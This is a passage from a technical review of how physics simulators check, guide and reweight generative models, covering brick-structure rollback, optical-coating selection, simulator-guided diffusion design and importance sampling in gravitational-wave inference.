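| On each brick | 100% | 24.0% |
| On each brick, with rollback | 100% | 98.8% |

A structure is valid if every brick passes the tests in step 1. Without checks, about a third of the valid structures were stable. Rejecting bad bricks made every structure valid, but only a quarter were stable, so replacing a colliding brick with a legal one often leaves a weak design. Most of the improvement came from rollback. The median structure took 2 rollbacks and 40.8 seconds. The structures matched their descriptions about as well as before, as measured by a network that compares images with text.

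The 98.8% pass rate is weaker evidence about physics than it looks, because the same analysis triggers the rollbacks and scores the results. The program stops only when a structure passes or the rollbacks run out, so the rate measures how often the model finds a passing design within the rollback limit. It failed to do so for three structures, the remaining 1.2%. To test whether the designs stand up in reality, Pun and colleagues had people and a pair of robot arms build some of them.

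### Rolling back compared with starting again

A simple model shows why rollback needs much less work than best-of-N selection. Suppose a design has 100 bricks, each brick is independently sound with probability q, and the final analysis correctly identifies the first faulty one. The design then passes with probability p = q¹⁰⁰, and a program that starts over after every failure generates 100/p bricks on average.

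With rollback, each position in the sequence goes wrong (1 − q)/q times on average before the model gets it right. Each time, the program throws away that brick and all the bricks after it. The number thrown away is 100 for a fault in the first brick, 99 for one in the second and 1 for one in the last. These add up to 5,050, so the average total is

100 + 5,050 · (1 − q)/q

| Designs that pass first time | Bricks generated when starting again | Bricks generated with rollback |
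|---|---|---|
| 24% | 417 | 173 |
| 12.8% | 781 | 205 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 461 |

Rollback keeps the bricks that were right, while starting again requires all 100 bricks to be right in the same attempt, which becomes very unlikely when the model is even slightly worse at each step.

With checks on each brick, BrickGPT's rate is 24%. At that rate, the model predicts an average of 1.4 rollbacks, close to the measured median of 2. It also predicts that almost no design will need more than 100, but three of the 250 did. The faults in those designs were probably not independent. An early brick can be stable when it is placed but leave no good way to continue. A program that rolls back only to the first unstable brick leaves that early brick in place, so it can fail repeatedly.

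### Shapes outside the training data

*BrickAnything* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026) backtracks further. Its model receives a three-dimensional shape and describes each new brick by how it attaches to an earlier one, its parent. When the force analysis finds an unstable brick, the program removes that brick's parent and everything generated after the parent.

Ni and colleagues ran the clearest test of rollback under distribution shift in brick design. The training structures came from an older search algorithm, Legolization, and they kept only shapes that it had turned into stable structures. They then tested the model on 500 other shapes for which Legolization had succeeded and 500 for which it had failed.

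| Stable structures | Shapes the search algorithm could build | Shapes it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on each brick | 91.0% | 72.0% |
| Checks on each brick, with rollback | 100% | 82.4% |

Rollback repaired every failure on the familiar kind of shape but only just over a third of the failures on hard shapes. Some hard shapes may have no stable version in this grid with these eight brick types, and Ni and colleagues report particular trouble with slender parts and smooth curves. If a shape has no stable version, more sampling will not help and the system should abstain.

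Further training on pairs of better and worse designs raised the hard-shape figure to 83.4%. A version with the same network and data but BrickGPT's brick order and rollback rule reached 76.0%. It needed 6.75 rollbacks per successful design, compared with 0.42. The experiment changed the order and the rule together, so it can't show how much returning to the parent contributed. The rollback averages exclude designs that never became stable, which probably used the most rollbacks.

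### Training the checks into the model

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, object to the time that rejection and rollback take, and drop both. Their model, STABLE, first learns to imitate stable structures and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which each complete structure receives the reward

R = R_col + 5·(overlap with the target shape) + 3·(interlocking) + 2·(connectedness)

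R_col subtracts 2 points for every grid cell that more than one brick occupies, up to a limit of 10. Interlocking is the share of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two others, and connectedness is the share of occupied cells joined to the main part standing on the ground. These geometric rules replace a force analysis, which Xu and colleagues used only to evaluate the finished model. STABLE produces the structure in one pass at inference, without checks.

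After imitation alone, none of its structures were free of collisions. After reinforcement learning, 99% were. The comparison with BrickGPT is harder to interpret, because BrickGPT's results differ so much between the two papers:

| | STABLE | BrickGPT with rollback, as run by Xu and colleagues | BrickGPT with rollback, as reported by Pun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures without collisions | 99% | 100% | 100% |
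| Mean stability score | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Score of the weakest brick, averaged over structures | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.915 |
| Time per structure | 57.6 s (mean) | 895 s (mean) | 40.8 s (median) |

STABLE is either 15 times faster than BrickGPT or somewhat slower, depending on which figure one uses. A few requests use up all their rollbacks, and these affect a mean much more than a median. Xu and colleagues also tested on shapes given as lists of points, the input STABLE takes, whereas Pun and colleagues built BrickGPT for written descriptions. The claim of a large speed-up therefore needs a test with the same inputs and hardware.

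STABLE's stability figures cover only valid structures. Despite the reward for connectedness, only 49% of its structures were fully connected in a separate test, though on average 97% of a structure's occupied cells belonged to the main part. The stability and connectivity results may differ because a design in two pieces that each stand on the baseplate would pass the force analysis but fail the connectivity test.

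Neither paper tests unfamiliar kinds of request. Both use held-out examples from the same 21 object categories, and Pun and colleagues leave improving performance on unfamiliar requests to future work. If the models failed on such requests, BrickGPT would use more rollbacks, and its final analysis would show whether the structure was still unstable. STABLE would return an unstable structure without flagging it. One force analysis of STABLE's output would detect the instability and add less than 1% to its running time, so there is little reason to omit it, even if training has made rollback unnecessary in most cases.

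### Choosing among optical coatings

In optics, the simulator can be so fast that checking many candidates adds almost nothing to the running time. A thin-film coating is a stack of layers, each a fraction of a micrometre thick, that reflects some wavelengths and transmits others. The transfer-matrix method computes the reflection and transmission spectra directly from the layers' materials and thicknesses. The inverse problem, finding a stack with a desired spectrum, is much harder because there are so many possible stacks.

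Ma, Wang and Guo (2023), in *OptoGPT*, trained an inverse model on 10 million random stacks and their simulated spectra. The model builds a stack layer by layer from 18 materials, with up to 20 layers and thicknesses in steps of 10 nanometres. A design takes about 0.1 seconds, roughly as long as one simulation, and repeated sampling gives different stacks for the same target. When Ma and colleagues simulated the model's designs for 1,000 held-out spectra, the mean absolute error was 0.0258, on a scale where reflectance and transmittance run from 0 to 1. This was only slightly better than taking the closest stack from the training set, which gave 0.0296. Adjusting the thicknesses in the model's designs afterwards reduced their error to 0.0192.

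*PRISM* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator to choose between candidates. Its model predicts thickness as a continuous number and generates designs by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial stacks at each layer. The simulator then computes the spectrum of each finished stack, and the system selects the one with the smallest error, even if the model gave it a lower probability. Wang and colleagues tested this on random stacks like those in training and on 84 practical filters, such as heat-reflecting mirrors and filters that block a narrow band, whose spectra look quite different from those of the random stacks.

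| Method | Error on familiar targets | Error on 84 practical filters | Earth mover's distance on the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptoGPT | 0.059 | 0.356 | 97.25 |
| PRISM, single design | 0.012 | 0.244 | 77.63 |
| PRISM, best of five by simulation | 0.010 | 0.228 | 72.20 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.016 | 0.146 | 75.41 |

Simulated annealing starts from a stack and makes random changes, accepting some that make it worse but becoming stricter as it goes. It had by far the lowest pointwise error on the practical filters, although PRISM had done better on familiar targets. It also used far more simulation, with eight runs of 5,000 steps for each target compared with PRISM's five candidates. PRISM's error was about twenty times higher on the practical filters than on familiar targets, and choosing the best of five candidates reduced it by only 7%. Annealing found much better stacks that were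 not among PRISM's five candidates, though part of the error may be unavoidable because no stack can match some idealised filters exactly.

Generating more candidates would improve the best one slowly. With N independent candidates, on average 1/(N + 1) of the designs the model could generate would still beat the best candidate. With five candidates, that is one design in six, and reaching the best thousandth takes about a thousand candidates. Beam search probably does worse, because its candidates tend to share most of their layers.

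Wang and colleagues argue that pointwise error is unfair to PRISM because it favours smooth, average-looking spectra. They prefer the earth mover's distance, which measures how far parts of one curve must shift along the wavelength axis to match the other. By that measure, the re-ranked designs were about 4% better than annealing's, while PRISM's single designs were worse. The right measure depends on the filter, since a small shift in wavelength hardly matters for a heat-reflecting mirror but can ruin a filter meant to block one laser line. Under any measure, selecting the highest-scoring candidate also favours designs that the simulator overrates, although its equations are accurate enough for simple layered films to keep this effect small.

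### Searching for a replacement with few simulations

If every candidate fails, or if the inverse model returns only one answer and it fails, the system has to find a replacement elsewhere. Kang, Mu and colleagues designed GEESE to do this with as few simulator runs as possible (*Physics-Driven ML-Based Modelling for Correcting Inverse Estimation*).

It begins with a check. An inverse model proposes a state x, such as the design parameters of an aircraft engine that should deliver a given thrust and fuel consumption. The simulator computes the performance of x, and the system adds up several weighted errors:

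e(x) = Σ wᵢEᵢ(x)

If e(x) is at most a threshold ε, the system accepts the proposal. Otherwise GEESE simulates 64 random states and trains four neural networks to predict the errors that are expensive to compute. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. Find the state with the lowest predicted error and simulate it, unless even the prediction is well above ε. Stop if the simulated error is at most ε.
2. Among a set of randomly generated states, find the one on which the four networks disagree most, and simulate that too.
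3. Add the new results to the training data and update the networks.

The state in step 1 is a possible answer. The one in step 2 is usually a poor one, but it supplies data where the networks are least reliable. The networks only select which states to simulate, and the system accepts a state as a solution only after the simulator confirms it. Network errors can therefore waste simulator runs but cannot cause the system to accept a bad design.

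Kang and colleagues tested GEESE on 100 cases of each of three problems, with a limit of 1,000 simulator runs per case and ε = 0.075:

| Problem | Parameters | GEESE: mean runs (failures) | Bayesian optimisation | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 11 | 3.18 (0) | 3.29 (0) | 64.00 (0) |
| Electromechanical actuator | 20 | 51.65 (0) | 973.76 (97) | 130.56 (0) |
| Power inverter | 30 | 43.56 (0) | 112.66 (4) | 231.76 (13) |

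Bayesian optimisation also fits a statistical model to past runs and uses it to choose the next one. It was almost as good on the engine but failed on nearly every actuator. Of the nine methods compared, only GEESE never failed on the inverter.

GEESE's run counts leave out the 64 states it simulates before the cycle begins, since an average of 3.18 is too low to include them. Adding them gives about 67, 116 and 108 runs. Particle swarm optimisation, an older search method, needed only 64 on the actuator, and the genetic algorithm does slightly better than GEESE on the engine once the initial runs are counted. GEESE keeps its advantage on the inverter, mainly because the other methods failed in some cases. An engineer with many failed estimates to repair might use the same 64 runs for all of them, since the simulated performance of a state can be stored and compared with a new target.

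Whether those 64 runs are counted matters more when the simulator is slow. Kang and colleagues used simplified simulators that take at most five seconds per run, but they mention a detailed engine simulator that takes 53 minutes. At that speed, 3.18 runs would take under three hours and 67 runs about two and a half days. The number of runs also rises quickly with a stricter threshold. When Kang and colleagues lowered ε from 0.075 to 0.05 on the engine problem, GEESE needed about 20 runs in most of their tests, not counting the first 64.

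## Steering a generative model with simulator gradients

Best-of-N selection and rollback use a simulator to evaluate what a model has already generated. Some simulators can also compute a gradient, which describes how the result would change with each part of the design. A generative model can use this gradient to improve a design before it is complete. Most such work uses diffusion models, which generate a design in many small steps and can be corrected at each one.

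### From noise to a design

Take a design x₀ stored as an image, with each pixel either solid or empty. To train a diffusion model, developers mix such images with random noise ε:

x_t = a_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε

As t increases, a_t falls from 1 towards 0 and σ_t rises from 0 towards 1, until only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise in the noisy image. To generate a new design, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise each time.

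The predicted noise ε̂ also gives the direction towards more probable designs. If p(x_t) is the probability density of noisy designs, the gradient of its logarithm, known as the score, is approximately −ε̂/σ_t. Denoising therefore moves an image towards designs like those in the training data, whether or not they perform well.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

Suppose we want designs with a property y, such as a certain stiffness. Bayes' rule gives

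p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x_t removes p(y), which does not depend on the design:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term on the right is the score that the model has learned. The second, called guidance, is the direction in which the desired property becomes more likely. Because the two terms are added, a developer can change the target or the kind of physics without retraining the model.

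Computing the second term requires a simulation, but a solver cannot do much with an image full of noise. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-guided diffusion models for inverse design of disordered metamaterials*, therefore simulate an estimate of the finished design. At each denoising step, the program does the following:

1. It estimates the clean design by removing all the predicted noise at once: x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t·ε̂)/a_t.
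2. It simulates x̂₀ and compares the result f(x̂₀) with the target. If the permitted mismatch is normally distributed with variance τ, the log-likelihood is −(y − f(x̂₀))²/2τ, plus a constant.
3. It differentiates this with respect to x_t, going back through the simulator and then through the network that made the estimate.
4. It adds the resulting gradient to the score and takes the denoising step.

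A smaller τ makes the guidance stronger. For the clamped beam, suppose the lengths in the training data are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and we want a deflection of 27, which needs a length of 3. That is six standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-N selection would need about three billion candidates for a 95% chance of one that long. With guidance and a tolerance √τ of 2, the most probable length is 2.86, which gives a deflection of 23.5. With a tolerance of 0.5, the most probable length is 2.99, which gives a deflection of 26.8.

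Guidance gives the training data less weight, so it can reach designs that selection would almost never find. However, this calculation uses the exact score at every length. A network's training data would include almost no beams with lengths near 3, so its score there would be an extrapolation.

### A gradient for every pixel from one extra solve

A 64 × 64 pixel image has 4,096 design variables. Computing the gradient by changing each variable slightly and simulating again would take 4,096 extra solves per denoising step. The adjoint method computes the same gradient with about one extra solve.

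Let the solver find u from Au = b, where A depends on the design x, and let the performance be cᵀu. Differentiating the equation with respect to one variable xᵢ gives A(∂u/∂xᵢ) = −(∂A/∂xᵢ)u. The change in performance is therefore

∂(cᵀu)/∂xᵢ = −zᵀ(∂A/∂xᵢ)u, where Aᵀz = c

This is the same z that converts a residual into the error in a single quantity. Because z does not depend on i, one solve for u and one for z are enough for all 4,096 pixels, and each pixel then needs only a small multiplication.

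For example, suppose two springs hang one below the other, the upper with stiffness 1 and the lower with stiffness 2, and a force of 1 pulls the bottom end down. The upper spring stretches by 1 and the lower by 0.5. We want the gradient of the bottom end's movement with respect to each stiffness. Because the load acts at the same point whose movement we measure, z equals u, and each gradient is minus the square of that spring's stretch, which is −1 for the upper spring and −0.25 for the lower. A small increase in the upper spring's stiffness therefore reduces the movement four times as much as the same increase in the lower spring's.

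For a process that changes over time, the program works backwards through all the time steps, so it must store or recompute the intermediate states. Solvers written in a framework with automatic differentiation can do much of this without hand-derived equations.

### Foams with a chosen behaviour

A metamaterial gets its unusual properties from its internal structure rather than from what it is made of. In a disordered metamaterial, that structure does not repeat. Xie and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 6,400 synthetic images of disordered metamaterial foams, and the training data included no physical results. They then used the same model for three design tasks, changing only the simulator and the target.

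The first target was a thermal conductivity of 30 watts per metre-kelvin, for a solid that conducts heat 100 times better than the gas in its pores. A finite-element solver, which divides the foam into small elements, supplied the gradients. Five generated foams missed the target by about 0.1 on average, or 0.4%.

In the second task, the foam had to follow a given curve of force against compression. This is harder to simulate because the walls bend, buckle and touch. Xie and colleagues used the material point method, which represents the material as moving particles and computes forces on a grid. Simulating 15 millimetres of compression takes 10,000 time steps at their settings, and the gradient passes back through all of them. In one example, the typical error in force fell from about 280 newtons to below 70 within 20 of the 50 denoising steps.

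They also 3D-printed the foams, five for each of four target curves, and compressed them. The measured curves followed the two simple targets closely and the two with buckling or a long plateau less closely. These tests are valuable because guidance, like any optimisation, can lead to designs that the simulator overrates. The results support the simulator only for this resin and kind of foam, for which Xie and colleagues had calibrated it against experiments.

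The third task was to generate a foam with a fixed share of solid material that absorbs as much energy as possible under a load that cracks it. Ten unguided foams absorbed 0.88 millijoules on average, and five guided foams averaged 1.99. The guided foams contained slightly more solid (45.2% of the volume compared with 44.2%), too small a difference to explain a doubling. The comparison with unguided foams doesn't show whether an ordinary optimiser with the same number of solves would have done as well.

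### Light around a bend

Seo, Um and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Physics-guided and fabrication-aware inverse design of photonic devices using diffusion models*. One task was to guide infrared light around a bend inside a square 10 micrometres wide by making each of 4,096 pixels either silicon or silica. They computed the gradient from two simulations. The first sends light in from the source, and the second sends it backwards from the place it should reach. The product of the two fields at a pixel gives the gradient there.

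Each method ran for 100 steps, which took 200 simulations. The table shows the share of light each finished design delivered, with a curved waveguide drawn by intuition for comparison. MMA and SLSQP are standard optimisers that use the same adjoint gradients.

| Method | Light delivered |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model with adjoint guidance, mean of three runs | 98.0% |
| SLSQP | 87.0% |
| Curve drawn by intuition | 82.7% |
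| MMA | 62.0% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 17.9% |

During the search, the optimisers can use materials intermediate between silicon and silica, which nobody can manufacture. MMA found efficient designs that used these materials, but the designs lost much of their efficiency when the program forced every pixel to one material or the other. The diffusion model was trained only on two-material images, so its score pushed each pixel towards one of the two. Its advantage may therefore come as much from keeping designs manufacturable as from a better search, and tuning the optimisers more carefully might narrow the gap. The guided model also did better with larger minimum feature sizes, with other numbers of steps, and in a second task that sorted light by colour in an image sensor.

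The training images were 30,000 random patterns of smooth blobs. Without guidance, the model's designs performed poorly, so nearly all the information about what makes a good waveguide came from the simulator. This suggests that, under distribution shift, the model can keep the designs' texture and feature size close to the training data, where it is reliable, while the simulator guides them toward performance rarely found in that data.

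Seo and colleagues contrast their 200 simulations with the 100,000 or more that other deep-learning methods need. However, an inverse model needs those simulations only once, for training, and can then be reused for every later request. At 200 simulations per design, guidance reaches 100,000 simulations after 500 designs.

### Solvers that provide no gradient

Engineers often use commercial programs such as Ansys Fluent for fluids or Abaqus for structures, and may have no way to differentiate through them. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion*, replace the gradient with a set of trial designs. At each denoising step, the diffusion model supplies a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The program draws N samples xᵢ from it, scores them, and gives each a weight rᵢ according to its rank. It then moves the mean towards the better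 samples:

μ_new = μ + (α/N) · Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ − μ)

where α sets the strength. To see why this works, use the scores themselves as weights and suppose that the score is nearly linear around μ, with slope g. A sample's score then depends on its displacement through gᵀ(xᵢ − μ), and the average of score times displacement equals the covariance matrix times g. This is the same update that gradient guidance would make. Using ranks prevents a single extreme score from dominating.

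The estimate is noisy. If the score is linear and the noise is equal in all 4,096 pixels, 30 samples give a direction that is on average about 85 degrees from the true gradient, only slightly better than a random direction. Wei and colleagues reply that the difficulty depends on the number of independent features that affect performance, which is often far smaller than the number of pixels.

The experiments used 30 samples at each of the last 50 denoising steps, or 1,500 evaluations per design. All 1,000 guided channel layouts had a lower pressure drop than the unguided layouts generated from the same starting noise, and guiding only the last 10 steps, with 300 evaluations, still helped. But the scores came from a trained network instead of a flow solver, so the experiments show that the update can improve a score without derivatives and don't test it with a real solver. The published algorithm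 also scores partly noisy samples. A network will return a number for these, while a solver would probably need a clean estimate of each one first.

### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

A surrogate is a neural network, so its gradients are easy to compute. *HeatGen* (Keramati, Sadeghi and Jaiman, 2025) uses two surrogates to guide a diffusion model that designs heatsinks. One predicts the pressure needed to push air through the fins, and the other predicts the surface temperature. The training data came from 27,500 simulations with a simplified solver, which treats the heatsink as two flat layers that exchange heat. Keramati and colleagues report pressure drops up to 10% lower than those found by conventional black-box optimisation. A user can also change the temperature limit without retraining.

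At 200 simulations per design, those 27,500 runs would have been enough to guide about 140 designs with the solver itself, if the runs took equally long. For a company that designs thousands of heatsinks, the surrogate clearly needs less compute. But it brings back the risk of objective hacking. With the fluidic chips, guidance by a data-driven surrogate lowered the predicted pressure drops without significantly lowering the simulated ones.

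D2C, introduced in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026), is designed to limit this risk. Its diffusion model takes a list of target performance figures as input. When the sampler adds no fresh noise, the finished design is a differentiable function of that list and the starting noise. D2C passes the surrogate's gradient back through every denoising step to adjust only the list, keeping the diffusion model and the surrogate fixed.

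One application of D2C is the laser pulse that compresses a fuel capsule in a fusion experiment. A pulse has 256 values, but D2C changes only 20 requested figures and keeps them within their training range. The search therefore has far fewer ways to exploit the surrogate than if it changed the pulse values directly. D2C discards candidates that violate limits on energy, smoothness or frequency content, and keeps the original pulse if no candidates remain.

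The second application schedules a data centre's work to reduce carbon emissions. The table gives the average improvement over the original pulse or schedule:

| Method | Randomly chosen pulses | Highest-yield pulses | Data-centre emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the design itself | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Best of the other methods | 5.4% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| D2C | 18.0% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

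The data-centre result is more convincing than the fusion result because a physics-based simulator scored the schedules, while a second surrogate scored the fusion pulses. That surrogate's average error against the fusion simulator was below 1%, but it was trained on the same collection of simulations as the first surrogate, so both may overrate the same unfamiliar pulses. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also ran the fusion simulator itself on 20 pulses designed by experts and found an average gain of 9.8%, which supports the method, though on a different and much smaller set of pulses.

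The D2C paper claims only that the method reduces exploitation of the surrogate, and acknowledges that a poorly calibrated surrogate can still lead to bad designs. The protection also depends on having several performance figures to adjust. On standard benchmarks with a single score, changing the requested score gave too little control, so the starting noise, which has as many values as the design, was optimised instead.

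### Where guidance breaks

Early in denoising, the estimate x̂₀ is an average over many possible designs, and may not itself be a possible design. For example, every pixel in a foam image could be grey because solid and gas are equally likely. With the conductivities of 100 and 1 that Xie and colleagues use, their interpolation gives the grey material a conductivity of 50.5. A real foam that is half solid would also have a conductivity of 50.5 if the solid formed straight columns along the heat flow, but only 1.98 if it formed layers across the flow. The simulator solves its equations correctly for the grey material, but the result is a poor guide to the foam that denoising will produce.

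Xie and colleagues reduce this problem by pushing grey pixels towards solid or gas before each simulation, gently at first and then more sharply. A pixel at 0.6 becomes 0.73 at the start of denoising and 0.88 at the end, but a pixel at exactly 0.5 doesn't change. They also raise the guidance strength from zero as denoising proceeds. But if guidance waits until the gradients are reliable, the overall layout may already be settled.

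Guidance that is too strong causes a different failure. The network learned to denoise images with ordinary noise, but a large change from the simulator's gradient produces images unlike those, so the network's next prediction may be poor. In the waveguide task, efficiency was near its best at a guidance strength of about 1 and could fall at 2 or above. Xie and colleagues also warn that overly strong guidance can lead to slow convergence and unreasonable designs. Even with moderate guidance, the training data limits what a model can generate, so their foam model cannot produce a layered or periodic material.

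Both groups also rescale the gradient to keep the sampler stable. The updates then no longer follow Bayes' rule, under which a design far from the target should receive a stronger push than one close to it. The results are therefore best treated as optimised designs that resemble the training data. Their spread does not measure how probable each design is, which matters when the aim is to infer the cause of an observation.

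Finally, guidance requires a solve at every guided step. If one simulation takes an hour, the 200 simulations used for a single design in the waveguide study would take more than eight days. Extra processors help less than with best-of-N selection, because each guided step starts from the previous step's result, whereas separate candidates can be simulated in parallel. Selection may therefore be faster when the solver is slow and many processors are available, provided the model produces good designs often enough.

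## Reweighting a model's samples with a physical likelihood

When a network infers the cause of a measurement, the user needs to know how probable each answer is, whereas a guided design only has to perform well. For example, when two black holes merge, detectors record a gravitational wave, and astronomers want to know which masses, spins and distances could have produced it. Many combinations fit the same noisy recording, so the answer is a probability distribution. A network can return plausible samples in the wrong proportions, and astronomers can correct those proportions with a physical model of the signal.

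### Weighting the samples

Let d be the measured data and θ a possible cause. The prior p(θ) is the probability of θ before the measurement, and the likelihood p(d | θ) is the probability of measuring d if θ is the cause. By Bayes' rule, the correct distribution is proportional to the product of the two and is called the posterior. To compute the likelihood, the program simulates the signal that θ would produce and compares it with d. If the noise is normally distributed, the log-likelihood is minus the squared mismatch divided by 2σ², plus a constant, as in guidance. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

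The network draws samples from its own distribution q(θ | d), which approximates the posterior. Importance sampling gives each sample the weight

w = p(θ) · p(d | θ) / q(θ | d)

Dividing by q compensates for causes that the network proposes too often or too rarely. In the beam example, candidate lengths of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.15 received 28%, 65% and 7% of the weight from the likelihood alone. These shares are correct only if the ratio of the prior to the network's density is the same at all three lengths. If the prior is uniform but the network's density is twice as high at 2.9 as at the other two lengths, the weight of the 2.9 candidate should be halved. After renormalizing, the shares become 16%, 76% and 8%.

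This requires a network whose density we can compute. The usual choice is a normalising flow, which turns normally distributed random numbers into samples through a series of reversible steps. The program can calculate the density, q, from how much each step stretches or compresses the space.

If q equals the posterior, all the weights are equal. The sampling efficiency measures how close n samples come to this:

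ε = (Σw)² / (n · Σw²)

Five equal weights give 5²/(5 × 5), or 100%. Weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 14²/(5 × 104), or 38%, so these five samples are equivalent to about 1.9 independent samples from the posterior.

One set of simulations is enough both to correct the network's answer and to detect when it was poor. Weighting the samples restores the right proportions among them, and the more uneven the weights are, the more correction the answer needed.

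The average weight estimates the evidence, p(d), which astronomers use to compare signal models. The relative sampling error of this estimate is √((1 − ε)/(nε)), or about 1% for n = 100,000 samples at an efficiency of ε = 10%.

### Black-hole mergers

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to DINGO, a normalising flow for gravitational waves. Earlier work had combined neural networks with importance sampling, but this paper extended the combination to a network that is trained once and reused for every new measurement.

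DINGO trains on simulated pairs of causes and recordings, learning to give higher density to the true cause of each recording. The training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero density to a cause that occurs, so errors tend to make the distribution too broad. A distribution that is too broad wastes samples, but weighting can correct it.

For two well-studied mergers, Dax and colleagues compared the results with those of a standard sampler, which explores the posterior step by step, computing the likelihood each time. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and treated distributions with values up to 0.002 as indistinguishable. For the harder merger, reweighting reduced the average divergence across all parameters from 0.0090 to 0.0007 and the largest from 0.053 to 0.0022. A second standard sampler differed from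 the first by 0.0011 on average, slightly more than the reweighted network did.

They then analysed 42 mergers with two waveform models, which are simulators that compute the signal from the masses, spins and other parameters. With 100,000 samples per merger, one graphics processor and 64 processor cores, each merger usually took less than an hour with the faster model and about 10 hours with the slower one. Standard samplers would need several months per merger with the slower model.

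The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster waveform model and 4.4% with the slower one. A fairly accurate network could still produce efficiencies this low, because efficiencies multiply across independent parameters. With 15 such parameters, an efficiency of 86% on each gives about 10% overall.

Efficiency fell below 1% for four mergers with the faster model and for eight with the slower one. Several of the low-efficiency recordings contained detector glitches, and two mergers had masses near the edge of the training range. But one merger had an efficiency of 15.2% with one waveform model and 0.2% with the other on the same recording. A low efficiency shows that the network and the likelihood disagree, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

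Dax and colleagues also deliberately tested whether low efficiency flags bad data. A recording with a glitch and no signal gave an efficiency of about 0.001%. In another test, they adjusted artificial data until a simpler version of the network returned almost the same distribution as for a real merger. The efficiency still differed, at 1.48% for the real data and 0.006% for the artificial data.

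### Lensed signals and other recent uses

The gravity of a massive object can bend a gravitational wave so that two overlapping copies reach the detectors. In *Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing using deep learning*, Chan, Magaña Zertuche and colleagues (2025) trained one network on such lensed signals and another on ordinary ones. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the evidence for the two signal models, measures how strongly a recording favours lensing.

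In Chan and colleagues' main example, the efficiency was 2.3% and the Bayes factor was 10^18.9, close to the 10^19.0 from bilby, a standard inference program. The analysis took about 40 seconds, while conventional methods can take weeks. This speed let them analyse more than 13,000 simulated signals and estimate how often an ordinary merger looks lensed by chance. The analysis favoured lensing for about 2% of the ordinary mergers.

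In their tests, efficiencies ranged from about 0.01% to 10% and tended to be higher for distant mergers, whose weaker signals leave a broader posterior that is easier for a network to match. A low efficiency can therefore result from an unusually clear recording as well as from an unfamiliar one.

With n samples, the efficiency can't fall below 1/n, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. For one simulated merger without lensing, 50,000 samples gave this minimum of 0.002%. The result favoured lensing by a factor of 17, while bilby slightly favoured no lensing. Chan and colleagues therefore excluded signals with efficiencies below 0.01%.

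They consider the results above that limit consistent with bilby, but the individual comparisons cast some doubt on this. In all 12 cases where both networks passed the limit, bilby gave the larger Bayes factor, by up to 4.5 times. In one case, efficiencies of 2.5% and 10.6% imply a sampling error of about 3%, yet bilby's Bayes factor was 4.3 times larger. The network for lensed signals may be missing part of the posterior, which would lower its evidence, or the error may be in bilby. Dax and colleagues had seen a much smaller difference in the same direction, and it disappeared when they reweighted bilby's own samples. This suggests the error is in bilby, though they caution that the test was not fully independent.

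The lowest acceptable efficiency depends mainly on computing time. *BilbyFlow* (2026), which presents a software package for this kind of inference, treats 1% or more as good. Far below that, reweighting may take as long as a standard sampler. But *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports a large improvement even at 0.2%. In its worst test case, the divergence in the inferred mass fell from 0.355 to 0.0105 bits, on a scale where 1 bit means no overlap. The network generated a million samples within 80 seconds, but the whole calculation took about 12 processor hours and produced the equivalent of about 2,000 independent samples.

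*Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses reweighting to look for deviations from Einstein's theory. Its network proposes 20 parameters together, and the program adds the orbital phase separately. Dax and colleagues introduced this separate step because DINGO had trouble learning the phase. They used the simulator to calculate it from the likelihood on a fine grid.

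### Adjusting a network for a new seismic survey

Reweighting becomes impractical when the unknown is a whole image. Seismic imaging, for example, reconstructs rock layers from the echoes of waves sent into the ground from the surface. In *Reliable amortized variational inference with physics-based latent distribution correction*, Siahkoohi, Rizzuti and colleagues (2022) worked with images of about 63,000 grid points. Even if a network were 99.9% efficient at each point, its overall efficiency would be less than 10⁻²⁷ if the errors were independent.

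Their method changes the samples instead of weighting them. The network is again a normalising flow, and its random inputs z are called latent variables. If the recordings y differ from those in training, these random numbers produce the wrong distribution of images. The method therefore replaces z with μ + s·z, giving each latent variable its own shift μ and scale s. It keeps the network fixed and minimises the average over z of

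‖y − F(x)‖²/2σ² + ½‖μ + s·z‖² − Σ log s

Here x is the image the network makes from μ + s·z, and F simulates the recordings this image would produce. The first term improves the fit to the real recordings. The second keeps the latent variables close to their usual range, and the third stops the distribution from collapsing to a single image.

For the beam, suppose a network infers a length of 2.8 + 0.1z from a deflection of 27 with a standard error of 2. The correction moves the estimate to about 2.93 and reduces its spread from 0.1 to about 0.06. The deflection alone would give 3.0, so the network's first answer still influences the estimate somewhat.

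Siahkoohi and colleagues trained their network on 4,750 images from a real survey, with simulated recordings from 102 sources. They then tested it with 25, 51 or 102 sources and noise 1.5 to 3 times stronger than in training. The table shows the quality of the average image in one severe case, where a higher signal-to-noise ratio means a smaller error:

| Method and data | Signal-to-noise ratio |
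|---|---|
| Network, 102 sources and original noise | 9.4 dB |
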